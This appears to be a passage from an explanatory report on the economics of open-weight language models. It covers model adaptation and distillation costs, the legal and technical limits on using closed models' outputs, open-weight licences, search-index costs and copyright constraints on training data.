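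### Who publishes models and who adapts them

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) tracked 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from 2020 to August 2025 on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights. Google, Meta and OpenAI's share of downloads fell sharply, while independent developers and community groups gained share. Chinese companies, especially Alibaba and DeepSeek, also gained share in 2025.

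Much of the wider participation came from people who adapt models. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of developers who take a company's base model and quantize it to run on weaker hardware, or fine-tune it for a particular style or task. This fits the difference in cost, since someone with a gaming computer can publish a quantized model in an afternoon, but few groups can afford to train a base model.

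Two other trends make it harder for newcomers to build a model from scratch. The average size of the models people download rose 17-fold. Developers also shared less about their training data, and in 2025 models with open weights but undisclosed data overtook fully open ones for the first time.

Download counts show fairly clearly that open weights have done more to spread adaptation than to spread pretraining, though the counts are an imperfect measure. Automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, and one person may download a model once and share it with many others.

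### Relying on larger models

Developers of small models still depend on larger ones. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes how Alibaba post-trained its smaller models by distilling from larger ones instead of putting each through the full process. In one comparison on Qwen3-8B, distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $3,600 compared with about $36,000. The distilled model also scored higher on a set of competition maths problems, at 74% compared with 68%. A developer without a strong larger model to distil from would therefore have to pay more and would get a weaker model.

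Google also used a teacher in pretraining. For each token, Gemma 3 learned from the teacher's probabilities for 256 possible next words. This may help to explain why Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version on a ninth as much text as Alibaba used. But the teacher also has to process the text, which reduces the saving. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters, processing 4 trillion tokens would cost about $300,000, more than twice the cost of training the student. Google could reuse the teacher's probabilities for several students, but sharing them with other developers would be difficult because, at 4 bytes each, they would take up about 4 petabytes.

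Developers who want to train on the outputs of the strongest models face legal and technical limits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. These terms are hard to enforce against one developer who collects a few thousand examples, but a university or an established company is unlikely to risk breaking them. The companies may also show only a summary of a model's reasoning, although the full reasoning is often the most useful part to imitate. Customers normally receive text without the full probabilities, so they cannot copy Google's method.

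Open-weight teachers remove most of these obstacles. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, even commercially. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation. Anyone with a copy can run the teacher privately and record as many of its output probabilities as they like. These teachers are somewhat weaker than the best closed models, but that may matter little to a developer whose student has only 4 billion parameters.

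A teacher may not need to be stronger than its student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that models still improved when weaker ones helped train them. In one test with 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than one with 8 billion. A group could therefore train its own small teacher first. However, these experiments cover only pretraining on fairly little text, so they do not show that a weak teacher can pass on the reasoning that models like R1 learn through reinforcement learning.

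A more serious worry is that companies may stop paying for open-weight teachers. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, spent $312 million in the first half of 2025 and earned $27 million, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax, another Chinese open-weight developer, spent $314 million in the first nine months of the year and earned $53 million. Research computing was the largest expense for both. Investors were therefore paying for most of the work that small developers could use for free. Those investors may eventually want the companies to charge for it.

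### Search indexes and licensed text

A small model that looks up facts also needs something to search, and searching can cost more than training the model. Commercial search services typically charge around half a cent or more per query. If a million people each made five searches a day at half a cent each, the bill would be about $9 million a year, more than seven times the cost of training Qwen3-4B. A large customer could negotiate a discount, but the bill would still grow with use, unlike the training cost.

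Few companies own an index of the whole web. Britain's competition regulator reported in 2020 that Google's index held 500 to 600 billion pages. Sphere, the public collection that Ponkshe and colleagues searched, is about one four-thousandth that size. It is also fixed, so a model that relies on it cannot find anything published after the collection was made.

In August 2025, Microsoft closed the service that let outside developers query Bing directly and pointed them to a replacement within its own AI platform. Developers who had built a local model around the old service had to switch to another provider or send users' questions through Microsoft's system.

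Public data makes it possible to build an alternative. The non-profit Common Crawl regularly collects billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. Indexing 2.5 billion pages of 1,000 tokens each with a 600-million-parameter network would cost about $4,000 in computing, and the text would take up about 10 terabytes. The hard part comes after indexing and includes removing spam, ranking the results, collecting new pages and running enough servers to answer quickly. A university or public library could probably manage this for a limited field such as medicine or law, but a general search engine would be much harder.

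Much of the best training text is copyrighted. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A small developer could not afford a settlement that large, or outbid a large company for the right to use a newspaper's archive. Website owners have also begun to block the programs that collect training text, though companies that collected it earlier still have their copies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within about a year, website owners had restricted more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used public dataset.

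Some developers avoid the problem by using only text that anyone may reuse. In 2025, a group that included EleutherAI released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma. The longer training run used 2 trillion tokens and would cost about $120,000 by the rule above. The group found that the models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at the same size. Those Llama models date from 2023, though, and the Common Pile holds only about one-eighteenth as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-4B.
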